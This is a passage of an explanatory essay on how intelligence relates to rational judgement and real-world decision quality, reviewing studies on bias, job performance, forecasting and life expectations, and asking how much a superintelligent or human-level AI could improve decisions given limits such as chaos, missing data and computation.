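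People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But greater numeracy improved their accuracy by about the same amount whether they liked the answer or not. On guns, the topic of the original study, the pattern was reversed, with a bias of 19 points among less numerate people and only 2 points among more numerate ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

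Stagnaro and colleagues also listed ten earlier attempts by independent teams. One, in Australia, reproduced the original finding, six did not, and three had mixed results. One of the six, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), studied 746 people in Western Europe. Participants showed a bias about immigration, but the more numerate ones weren't more polarised. In another, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted data about the pandemic equally well, so there was no political bias for numeracy to increase.

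There is strong evidence that numeracy doesn't generally make people more biased. The evidence also shows why accuracy and bias should be measured separately. In a hypothetical example, less numerate people answer correctly 50 per cent of the time when they like the correct answer and 41 per cent when they don't. More numerate people score 70 and 61 per cent. The more numerate group is 20 points more accurate, but both groups have the same 9-point bias.

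Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tried to reduce the bias by making the problem easier. Participants interpreted a table about whether Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. In the first experiment, with 974 people in Britain, a written explanation of the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. So people accept unwelcome evidence more readily when they can see the answer without working it out. But few political arguments depend only on comparing two percentages, and the bias might be harder to reduce this way when the evidence is vaguer.

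*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (2026) found that people who scored higher on tests of scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection were better at telling conspiracy claims apart. This accuracy was a much better guide to their reasoning ability than how readily they rejected such claims in general. People with greater ability were also more accurate in the experiments with political data.

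### How far apart are intelligence and rationality?

Correlations are hard to interpret on their own, so the table converts three of them into more familiar terms. It assumes that both qualities follow a bell curve. About 98 per cent of people have an IQ below 130.

| Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is also more rational | People with an IQ of 130 who are less rational than average |
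|---|---|---|
| 0, as for myside bias in Stanovich and West's studies | 50% | 50% |
| 0.30, typical of a single reasoning task | 60% | 26% |
| 0.54, as in Burgoyne and colleagues' combined measure | 68% | 10% |

The last row is the best available estimate for reasoning about probability when people know they are solving a problem. Here intelligence and rationality overlap a great deal, more than Stanovich's early figures suggested. Even so, the less intelligent of two people would be the better reasoner about a third of the time.

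The first row is closer to the truth when nothing warns people that they might be biased, particularly if they already care about the answer. Some of the zeros may hide a small advantage for more intelligent people, but there is little sign of a large one. Intelligence mostly helps people reason well once they realise they need to, and is much less help in noticing that need.

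## Do more intelligent people make better decisions in life and work?

Unlike laboratory problems, decisions about careers, money and health seldom have a known answer, so researchers usually judge them by their results, such as job performance, the accuracy of people's predictions and how often they get into trouble. More intelligent people do better on nearly all of these measures, with correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. Results also depend on luck, effort and opportunity, so they are only a rough guide to decision quality.

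### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Researchers usually express ability and outcomes in standard deviations, which measure how far people typically are from the average. On an IQ test, the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points, so a person two standard deviations above average has an IQ of 130.

If ability correlates with an outcome at 0.3, someone whose ability is two standard deviations above average has an expected outcome 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. Among people with the same ability, the standard deviation of the outcome is still √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, nearly as large as in the whole population.

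The expected gap between this person and someone of average ability is 0.6, and the standard deviation of the gap is 0.95 × √2, or about 1.35. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the more able person does better about 67 per cent of the time.

Higher intelligence is an unreliable advantage for one person but can be decisive for a group. If an employer compares the average results of 20 people with an IQ of 130 and 20 people with an IQ of 100, the higher-IQ group will be ahead about 98 per cent of the time.

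### Job performance

For more than twenty years, the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They accepted most of Schmidt and Hunter's calculation but rejected one statistical correction.

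The original figure came from several hundred studies by the US Employment Service. In most of them, researchers gave an aptitude test to people who already had the job and asked supervisors to rate their work. Hunter then calculated the correlation in three steps:

1. In jobs of medium complexity, test scores and ratings correlated at 0.28.
2. Hunter corrected for random error in the supervisors' ratings. He assumed a reliability of 0.6, which raised the figure to 0.28 ÷ √0.6, or about 0.36.
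3. If employers hire only the more able applicants, their employees will be more alike in ability than the applicants were, which weakens the correlation. Hunter assumed that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, and this raised the figure to 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues object to the third step. Hunter had estimated the spread among applicants by pooling employees from many jobs, as if the applicants for each job were as varied as the whole workforce. But the employers in these studies hadn't used the test to hire anyone. If they had hired by interview, for example, this would have narrowed the spread of their employees' test scores only to the extent that people who did well in the interview also did well on the test. To justify Hunter's correction, the hiring method and the test would have to correlate at 0.80 or more. The highest correlations Sackett and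 colleagues could find between different hiring methods were around 0.50, and at that level the correction is usually less than 10 per cent.

They also added newer American studies and two sets of European ones, and included jobs of every level of complexity. The average was 0.31 after correcting only for errors in the ratings. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the argument for leaving out the third step. Even so, the case against a correction as large as Hunter's is strong. A 10 per cent correction would raise 0.31 only to about 0.34.

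If the correlation between intelligence and job performance is 0.51, someone with an IQ of 130 has an 80 per cent chance of doing a job better than someone of average ability. If it is 0.31, the chance is 68 per cent. Sackett and colleagues found correlations higher than 0.31 for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions (0.42), and for tests of knowledge about the job (0.40). So knowing what a person has learned about a job may be more useful than knowing their general ability, although able people also tend to learn more.

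### Forecasting world events

A supervisor's rating may reflect punctuality or charm as much as good decisions. Forecasts are a purer test of judgement, since researchers can score them against what happened. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. The forecasts came from 743 people on the winning team, which became known as the Good Judgment Project.

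They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and the outcome. If someone gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The forecasters averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gives every outcome an equal chance.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with accuracy |
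|---|---|
| How often the forecaster updated a forecast | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in reasoning about probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Mellers and colleagues assigned people to teams and training at random, so the teams and training probably caused those differences. The training taught forecasters to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. Teams of about 15 people shared articles online and criticised one another's reasoning.

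Teamwork and training had large effects on accuracy compared with intelligence. If half of the forecasters worked in teams, a correlation of 0.30 means that they were 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than those who worked alone. An extra standard deviation of intelligence was associated with a gain of only 0.22 standard deviations in accuracy, so working in a team made about as much difference as 2.7 extra standard deviations of intelligence. If half of the forecasters were trained, training made about as much difference as 1.5.

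This comparison is skewed against intelligence for two reasons. The forecasters scored close to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology average on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and their unusually high ability probably weakened the correlation. Teams also gave their members more information, so part of their advantage didn't come from better judgement.

The high figure for updating needs even more caution, because someone who revises a forecast can use the latest news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the effect disappeared, but intelligence still predicted accuracy.

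Intelligence seemed to matter less as forecasters gained experience. Scores on a pattern-recognition test correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. Before the analysis, Mellers and colleagues had suggested that such a decline would point to practice as a "cognitive leveler". But the forecasters received constant feedback on their scores, which most people who make important decisions don't get.

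### Expectations about one's own life

In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), the economist Chris Dawson tested how accurately 3,946 people in England aged over 50 predicted their own survival. In repeated interviews between 2002 and 2019, they estimated their chances of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85, and Dawson compared their answers with official life tables. The average error was about 18 percentage points.

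*People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* (Dolan, 2025) reports that errors in these predictions were nearly 20 per cent smaller for each extra standard deviation of IQ. People with lower IQs made larger errors, both optimistic and pessimistic, and their answers varied more from one interview to the next.

The figure of 20 per cent relies on genetics. Chance partly determines which genetic variants people inherit from their parents, so Dawson used variants linked to IQ as a kind of natural experiment. A direct comparison of test scores with errors gives a reduction of only about 10 per cent. The genetic estimate could be more accurate, because random error in the tests affects it less. But it would be misleading if the same variants influenced people's expectations other than through IQ.

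*The association between intelligence and lifespan is mostly genetic* (Arden, Luciano and colleagues, 2015) found that much the same genes could account for both intelligence and lifespan. A person with variants linked to high IQ might therefore have good reason to expect a different lifespan from the average. Measuring error against life tables creates a similar problem, because a healthy person who expects to outlive the average may be right but still counts as wrong. Dawson adjusted for health, lifestyle and parents' lifespans, which reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

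Studies of money avoid some of these difficulties. *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023), an earlier study by Dawson of 36,312 people in the UK, compared people's financial expectations with what later happened. People with lower cognitive ability were more likely to be too optimistic. *IQ, Expectations, and Choice* found that men's errors in forecasting inflation fell steadily as IQ rose. In an earlier version of that research, included in Marginal Revolution's *IQ economics > behavioral economics* (2019), men with above-average IQs made errors half as large as other men's.

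### From accurate beliefs to good choices

Accurate beliefs are useful only to people who act on them. Under standard economic theory, people should become more willing to spend when they expect prices to rise faster. In the inflation research, only men in the upper half of the IQ range did so. Dolan reports that Dawson has early evidence of the same pattern in retirement planning, where people with high IQs save more if they expect to live longer, but people with low IQs don't.

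In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff developed a test of decision-making skill called Adult Decision-Making Competence, with tasks such as choosing between products with several features and deciding whether to abandon a failing investment. They also asked people about bad outcomes in their lives, from missing a flight to spending a night in jail. People who did better on the test reported fewer bad outcomes, even after the researchers accounted for differences in cognitive ability.

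Decision-making competence and intelligence overlap but are not the same. A later review, *Decision-making competence*, suggests that competence also depends on motivation, experience and emotional control. But people reported their own histories, and some bad outcomes depend more on money than on judgement. For example, someone with savings can make the same mistake as someone without them and not have a cheque refused.

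### Running a complicated system

Managers and politicians make long series of decisions that affect one another. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner used computer simulations to study this kind of decision-making. In the best-known experiment, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town with its own factory. Intelligence test scores barely predicted who governed well. Successful mayors made more decisions and tested their ideas about why things were happening, while unsuccessful ones tended to jump from one problem to the next.

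Later research found that intelligence does matter for such tasks. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (2015), by Matthias Stadler and colleagues, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and problem-solving performance. At that correlation, someone with an IQ of 130 has about a 75 per cent chance of doing better than someone of average intelligence.

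The correlation was highest in studies that used the newest kind of test, in which people control several small systems instead of one large one. This may be because a single long simulation is an unreliable measure. If a mayor bankrupts the town in the second year, the remaining eight years show little about the mayor's ability. With several short simulations, one early mistake has less effect on the final score.

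However, the small systems leave out much of what made Lohhausen difficult. They have clear goals and few variables, so they are more like the puzzles in an intelligence test. A correlation of 0.43 is good evidence that intelligence helps people work out how an unfamiliar system behaves, but weaker evidence that it helps them set priorities for a town, where they must also decide what to aim for.

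### How much is due to education and family?

More intelligent children tend to have wealthier parents and to stay in education longer, and both could lead to better outcomes. Researchers often compare people with the same education and family background to separate these effects, but it's easy to adjust for too little or too much. Suppose an intelligent child goes to university, learns statistics there and later makes better investments. Researchers who don't adjust for education will attribute the effect of the university's teaching to intelligence, while those who do will miss that intelligence helped the child get in and learn the material.

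The studies of expectations suggest that background explains only part of the link. Education, income and social status did not account for the differences in inflation forecasts. When Dawson directly compared test scores with errors about lifespan, adjusting for education and wealth reduced the effect of IQ by roughly a fifth. His genetic estimate hardly changed, even when he also adjusted for parents' education and jobs.

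Scientific American's *Research Confirms a Link between Intelligence and Life Expectancy* reports a similar figure for lifespan. In a study of more than 900 people in Scotland, social class and deprivation accounted for about 30 per cent of the correlation between IQ and mortality. The remaining 70 per cent isn't necessarily due to better decisions. If the association is mostly genetic, as Arden and colleagues found, some genes may be good for both the brain and the rest of the body.

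### Does the benefit level off?

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) reports that people with greater cognitive ability in their youth later did better on most measures of education, work, health and social life. It draws on four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation, depending on the outcome (correlations of about 0.04 to 0.51). Nearly all of the relationships were close to a straight line, and the researchers found no level at which more ability became useless or harmful, contrary to a popular view that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120.

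*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then stayed at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

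Both findings could be true, because they answer different questions. Brown and colleagues looked at how people's lives turned out at different levels of ability, while Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at average ability at different levels of earnings. Suppose 30 per cent of very able people and 8 per cent of everyone else get a well-paid job, and a tenth of those workers in each group then reach the very top by luck alone. Very able people make up the same share of top earners as of other well-paid workers, so average ability stops rising with pay. But 3 per cent of all very able people reach the top, compared with 0.8 per cent of everyone else, so very able people are still almost four times as likely to get there.

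A University of Amsterdam press release (2023) suggests that luck and social background play a large part in who reaches the top, and notes that the study covers only men in Sweden. The plateau is also disputed. In *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, the economist Marko Terviö found that the relationship between ability and earnings becomes steeper near the top, whether one starts from ability or from earnings.

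On current evidence, more intelligence keeps helping throughout the range researchers can study, but that range is limited. If the participants in the four studies were typical of the population, only about 65 of them had an IQ above 145, and one or two had an IQ above 160.

### Beyond the human range

No study of people can show how well a mind far more intelligent than any person would make decisions. For example, ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* reports that in Dawson's results, the expected error in forecasts of lifespan was 26.4 percentage points for people two standard deviations below average in IQ and 12.1 points for people two above. The table extends these figures in three ways. With each extra standard deviation, the error falls by the same number of points in the first column of errors and by the same percentage in the second. In the third, it approaches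 a minimum of 5 points, perhaps because some uncertainty cannot be removed.

| IQ | Same number of points | Same percentage | Minimum of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 100 | 19.3 | 17.9 | 17.3 |
| 130 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 175 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| 250 | Below zero, which is impossible | 2.6 | 5.8 |

Between IQs of 70 and 130, the three curves are never more than two points apart. At 175, one curve implies almost perfect forecasts and another implies errors more than five times as large. The IQ scale itself also stops being meaningful at scores this high, because it measures how rare someone's performance is among people. An IQ of 250 would occur in about one person in 10²³, which is far more people than have ever lived.

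Much greater intelligence could still bring large benefits even if the correlation between intelligence and success among people is modest. A correlation depends partly on how much the people in a sample differ, which is why Hunter tried to correct for the narrow range of ability among employees. Suppose ability correlates with an outcome at 0.3 among people, and the same relationship holds in a group of minds whose abilities are ten times as spread out. The standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.95 in that group, so ability would almost completely determine who did best.

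Nobody knows whether the relationship would hold that far. Everyone in these studies had a human brain, a human memory and one lifetime of experience, so the results can't show what a mind would gain by reading every published study or working a thousand times as fast. They also can't show what it would lose without things nearly everyone has, such as a body and years of living with the consequences of their own choices.

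## How much can any intelligence improve a decision?

One of the three extrapolations of Dawson's results assumed that errors in lifespan forecasts never fall below 5 percentage points, because some uncertainty about when a person will die may be impossible to remove. Every decision-maker faces such limits, however intelligent. Some outcomes depend on chance, some information is missing, and some calculations are too large for any computer. Opponents respond to what a decision-maker does, and experiments take time. Sceptics argue that these limits would leave a superintelligent machine with much less to gain than enthusiasts expect. The possible gain depends on how close people already are to these limits.

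### Chance and missing information

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 per cent. One way to score a forecast is by its squared error, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For events with two outcomes, this is half the Brier score from the forecasting tournament. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who says 60 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22.

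In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term, 0.21 here, remains even with perfect judgement. The second is the error added by misjudging the chance, which is only 0.01.

However, the "true chance" usually depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose a new measurement divides events like this one into two equal groups, one with a 95 per cent chance of happening and the other with 45 per cent. A forecaster who uses it well has an expected error of about 0.15. The measurement therefore improves the score about six times as much as correcting the forecast from 60 to 70 per cent.

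Greater intelligence may not help much when nobody can make the necessary measurements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of particle physics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

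### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even very precise measurements soon become useless for prediction. Suppose the error doubles every two days. A measurement a thousand times as precise allows about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024) before the error becomes too large, which adds only about 20 days of prediction. Another 20 days would require a measurement a million times as precise as the original.

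Heninger (2023), in AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, gives the example of a ball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball hits a disk slightly off target, the curved edge sends it away at the wrong angle, and the error grows on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, which is twice the gap divided by the radius (2 × 5 ÷ 2).

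An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to make the ball miss the next disk. Quantum mechanics rules out a more precise launch, because fixing the ball's position more exactly would make its speed less certain. So nobody, however intelligent, could plan more than about 12 bounces ahead. Someone who can place the ball to within a millimetre can plan only about two bounces ahead, so ten million times more precision adds only about ten bounces.

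The limit is harder to locate in a real system such as the weather. An experiment by Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, suggests that the limit for detailed forecasts could be much further away than the two weeks or so that meteorologists have long thought. The paper also cites a lower estimate, that cutting the error in the starting data to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

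In one study, researchers used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to forecast the weather of 2020 after the fact. For each starting date, they compared GraphCast's forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting data slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. With the adjusted data, 15-day forecasts were about as accurate as ordinary 5-day ones, and forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

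The adjustments relied on knowing what the weather would be, so they don't let anyone forecast it a month ahead. Some of them also compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting data into a different AI model, the error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Still, if the atmosphere became unpredictable after two weeks, no starting data should have worked for so long. Experts may therefore have underestimated how far ahead better measurements could let them forecast.

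### Problems too large to compute

Even with perfect information, a decision-maker may not have time to find the best option. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion routes, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need almost two years to check them all. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could check every route for only 22 cities.

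A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that designing circuits and managing computer memory involve problems of this type. If so, an AI that tried to improve its own hardware and software might quickly face diminishing returns.

But the same commenter adds that problems in practice may be regular enough to be much easier than the worst cases. Good algorithms don't check every route, and researchers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. A delivery company also loses very little if its route is 1 per cent longer than the best one. Computational limits matter most when a nearly perfect answer is useless, as in breaking a secret code.

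### Opponents who respond

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses completely at random will, on average, win as often as they lose against any opponent, even a superintelligent machine. Most opponents are more predictable, but they can adapt, mislead and refuse to cooperate.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus argues that people who worry about superintelligent machines underestimate this obstacle. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Elkus also discusses Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small group and relied on subordinates who had reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond.

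These examples show that power and cleverness don't guarantee success, though Elkus accepts that they don't refute the more frightening predictions. Better decisions were also possible without perfect knowledge of other people's minds. Putin could have sought reports from people who had no reason to flatter him, and the fare software could have checked for drivers who logged off together.

### Can thinking alone solve problems?

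The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could cure cancer or ageing by reading every scientific paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. The missing data must come from experiments, which can't go faster than cells grow. He also argues that even physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

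Kelly (2017) argues that an AI system could not fully replace experiments with simulations, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Simplified models can help scientists choose which ideas to test, but someone still has to check the models against reality. Kelly applies this argument to AI itself, since inventing new kinds of mind also takes data and trial and error.

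Amodei agrees that intelligence isn't "magic fairy dust", but thinks it could still speed up science enormously. He proposes asking how much being smarter would help in each field, and how soon. He says a field short of data or time for experiments, for example, may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Laws, people's habits, unpredictable systems and physics can also hold a field back.

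Biology is his most detailed case. Amodei guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He gives two main reasons to think that these discoveries depend on skill:

- The same few researchers often make several of them.
- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

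He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. But he is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The evidence for a tenfold gain is fairly weak. Discoveries often look obvious in hindsight, and scientists who make one tend to get more money and better laboratories, which help them make the next. Amodei's point about clinical trials is more convincing. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. To detect an effect three times as large, they need only about a ninth as many. An AI system that designed better drugs would shorten the trials even if patients' bodies responded no faster.

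Kelly also expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, so he and Amodei disagree less than it first appears. Kelly's argument is strong against instant progress but doesn't rule out a tenfold acceleration. Whether AI could achieve that depends partly on how many experiments a better scientist could avoid.

Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, each test takes a week, and the laboratory can run ten tests at a time. A scientist who tests the samples individually will need about 50 weeks on average. A cleverer scientist numbers the samples in binary, using ten digits, and mixes portions of them into ten tests. The first test contains every sample with a 1 as its first digit, the second every sample with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. A positive result means that the contaminated sample has a 1 in that position, so after one week the ten results spell out its number. (This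 assumes that mixing the samples doesn't hide the contamination.)

Each test still takes a week, and no plan could guarantee success with fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 samples. The first scientist's plan was far above that ten-test minimum.

### Working around the limits

A decision-maker can also choose better by looking for more information or more options. The laboratory in the earlier example did best to choose experiment A, with an expected saving of 6 days, over experiment B, which had a 20 per cent chance of saving 20 days. Now suppose that a quick check can show whether B will work. The laboratory can then choose B if it will work and A otherwise, which raises the expected saving to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8 days. The check is therefore worth doing if it takes less than 2.8 days. Thinking of a third experiment, with a 90 per cent chance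 of saving 10 days, would instead raise the expected saving to 9 days, even if the laboratory could predict A and B no better than before.

Another way to deal with an unpredictable system is to avoid relying on predictions of it. A roof, for example, protects people from rain they couldn't have forecast a month earlier. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them. This keeps the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board, and the players score well despite the limit on predicting its path.

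It's sometimes possible to make a chaotic system predictable. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, normally swings chaotically, but *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that rapid vibration can hold it upright. The essay also objects to the argument from chaos because, if unpredictable systems made planning futile, people couldn't plan either. To show that a superintelligent machine would have little advantage, a sceptic would need to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding.

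Small advantages can also add up. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the event with a 70 per cent chance happens, and sells for 60 cents. A buyer who knows the true chance makes an average of 10 cents on each contract but still loses money 30 per cent of the time. After buying one contract on each of 100 such unrelated events, the buyer has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead. The difference in expected error between 0.21 and 0.22, which looked trivial on one forecast, is enough to make a reliable profit over many contracts.

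But buying more contracts doesn't always increase the advantage. If the buyer makes the same mistake on every contract, buying more increases the loss. Other traders may also notice the opportunity and push up the price. And many important decisions, such as whether to start a war, are made too rarely for an advantage to add up.

### How far are people from the limit?

How much a decision can be improved depends on how far it falls short of the best possible one, and we can't infer much about that gap from the fact that even perfect decisions have a limit. The same is true of the ceilings in growth models, where the room left below the ceiling is what matters. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, explain that there may be little room above human ability, either because people can already do a task almost perfectly or because the task is so hard that even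 a superintelligent machine would do it badly.

Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so people can learn to play it perfectly and draw against any opponent. Chess leaves far more room for skill. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish an Elo rating of 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. By the standard formula, a person with the record rating would score about one point in 110 games against Stockfish.

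In 2020 another program, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. Yet the essay argues that Stockfish doesn't understand every position better than every person does. A machine can therefore beat people almost every time and still make mistakes they can recognise.

Kelly asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at the maximum level of intelligence. In chess they aren't, since Stockfish plays better than any person. Its rating gives only a minimum for the distance between people and perfect play, because nobody knows how a perfect player would do. Guesses about what machines can't do have also turned out to be wrong. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that discovery depends heavily on luck, and points out that no program had taught itself to play chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so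 in 2017.

The stock market is a less clear-cut example. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes *Super Mario Bros.* The people selling the shares have heard of the game too, so the price already reflects its success. Market prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can tell whether they are too high or too low. The supplement calls prices "efficient" relative to anyone who can't predict their errors, and suggests that a superintelligent machine's decisions might likewise contain mistakes, but none that people could predict.

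People do sometimes beat the market. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to the book, mentions that Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years from an investment in Bank of America. But he was right about one company, and nobody beats the market on most shares most of the time. The difficulty of beating the market shows that an imperfect system can predict much better than almost any individual, but not how much better than the market a predictor could be. People would find market prices hard to beat whether those prices were close to the best possible predictions or much worse.

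We also don't know how much forecasts of world events could improve. The forecasters in the tournament had an average Brier score of 0.30. If every question had two possible outcomes with true chances of 90 and 10 per cent, a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.18. With chances of 95 and 5 per cent, the score would have been about 0.10. Nobody knows the true chances, so we can't tell how much of the 0.30 was avoidable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion.

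Researchers know least about decisions that are made only once, such as which law to pass or which company to buy. A company that buys a rival never finds out what would have happened if it hadn't. Judgement about which experiments to run should be easier to measure. A laboratory could ask its scientists to rank a long list of experiments, and then run all of them, including those the scientists would have rejected. Comparing their ranking with the best order in hindsight would exaggerate how much they could have improved, because some of the results would be due to luck. But if another person or an AI system consistently ranked the experiments better with the same information, the scientists could have improved by at least that much.

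## Would a human-level machine decide better than people?

A machine that only matched a human expert's judgement on any single question might still make better decisions, because it could think faster, run many copies of itself at once, remember everything it read and apply the same standard every time.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three ways for a mind to surpass people. A speed superintelligence does everything a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines so many smaller minds that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. A machine with ordinary human judgement couldn't be a quality superintelligence, but it could still gain a great deal from running faster and working in large groups.

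### Speed and memory

A machine that thought 100 times as fast as a person could put 800 hours of human thought, or 20 working weeks, into a decision due in eight hours. Extra thought can't replace an experiment that nobody has run. But people often decide badly because they don't have time to read what is already available, and a fast machine could read it all.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked an AI forecasting system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a probability of 7 per cent, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, said 5 to 10 per cent. The machines may have been no better than the human expert, but a team of such experts could have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of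 dollars. Most people who want a forecast would never pay that much, so without the machine they would have to guess.

Speed also lets a machine use a small advantage many times. One company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. A skilled person might need several hours to find one mispriced bet and work out the right price, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder, who has an interest in making his product look good, didn't expect to repeat the result. His AI had already taken most of the easy profits, and similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

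### Consistency

People often judge the same evidence differently on different days. To see how much this and other human weaknesses matter, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, compared experts with a formula or another fixed procedure. The fixed procedures were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. The experts did relatively worse when they also had information from interviews with the people they were assessing.

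A formula can even be more accurate than the expert it imitates. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell from personality test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula to predict their judgements from the scores. The formulas were fitted only to the psychologists' judgements, but their answers correlated with the true diagnoses at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists.

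This is possible because an expert's judgement is partly a rule and partly noise, and the formula keeps only the rule. Suppose the rule correlates with the truth at 0.40, and the expert's judgements correlate with the rule at 0.8. If everything else in those judgements is noise, they correlate with the truth at only 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32.

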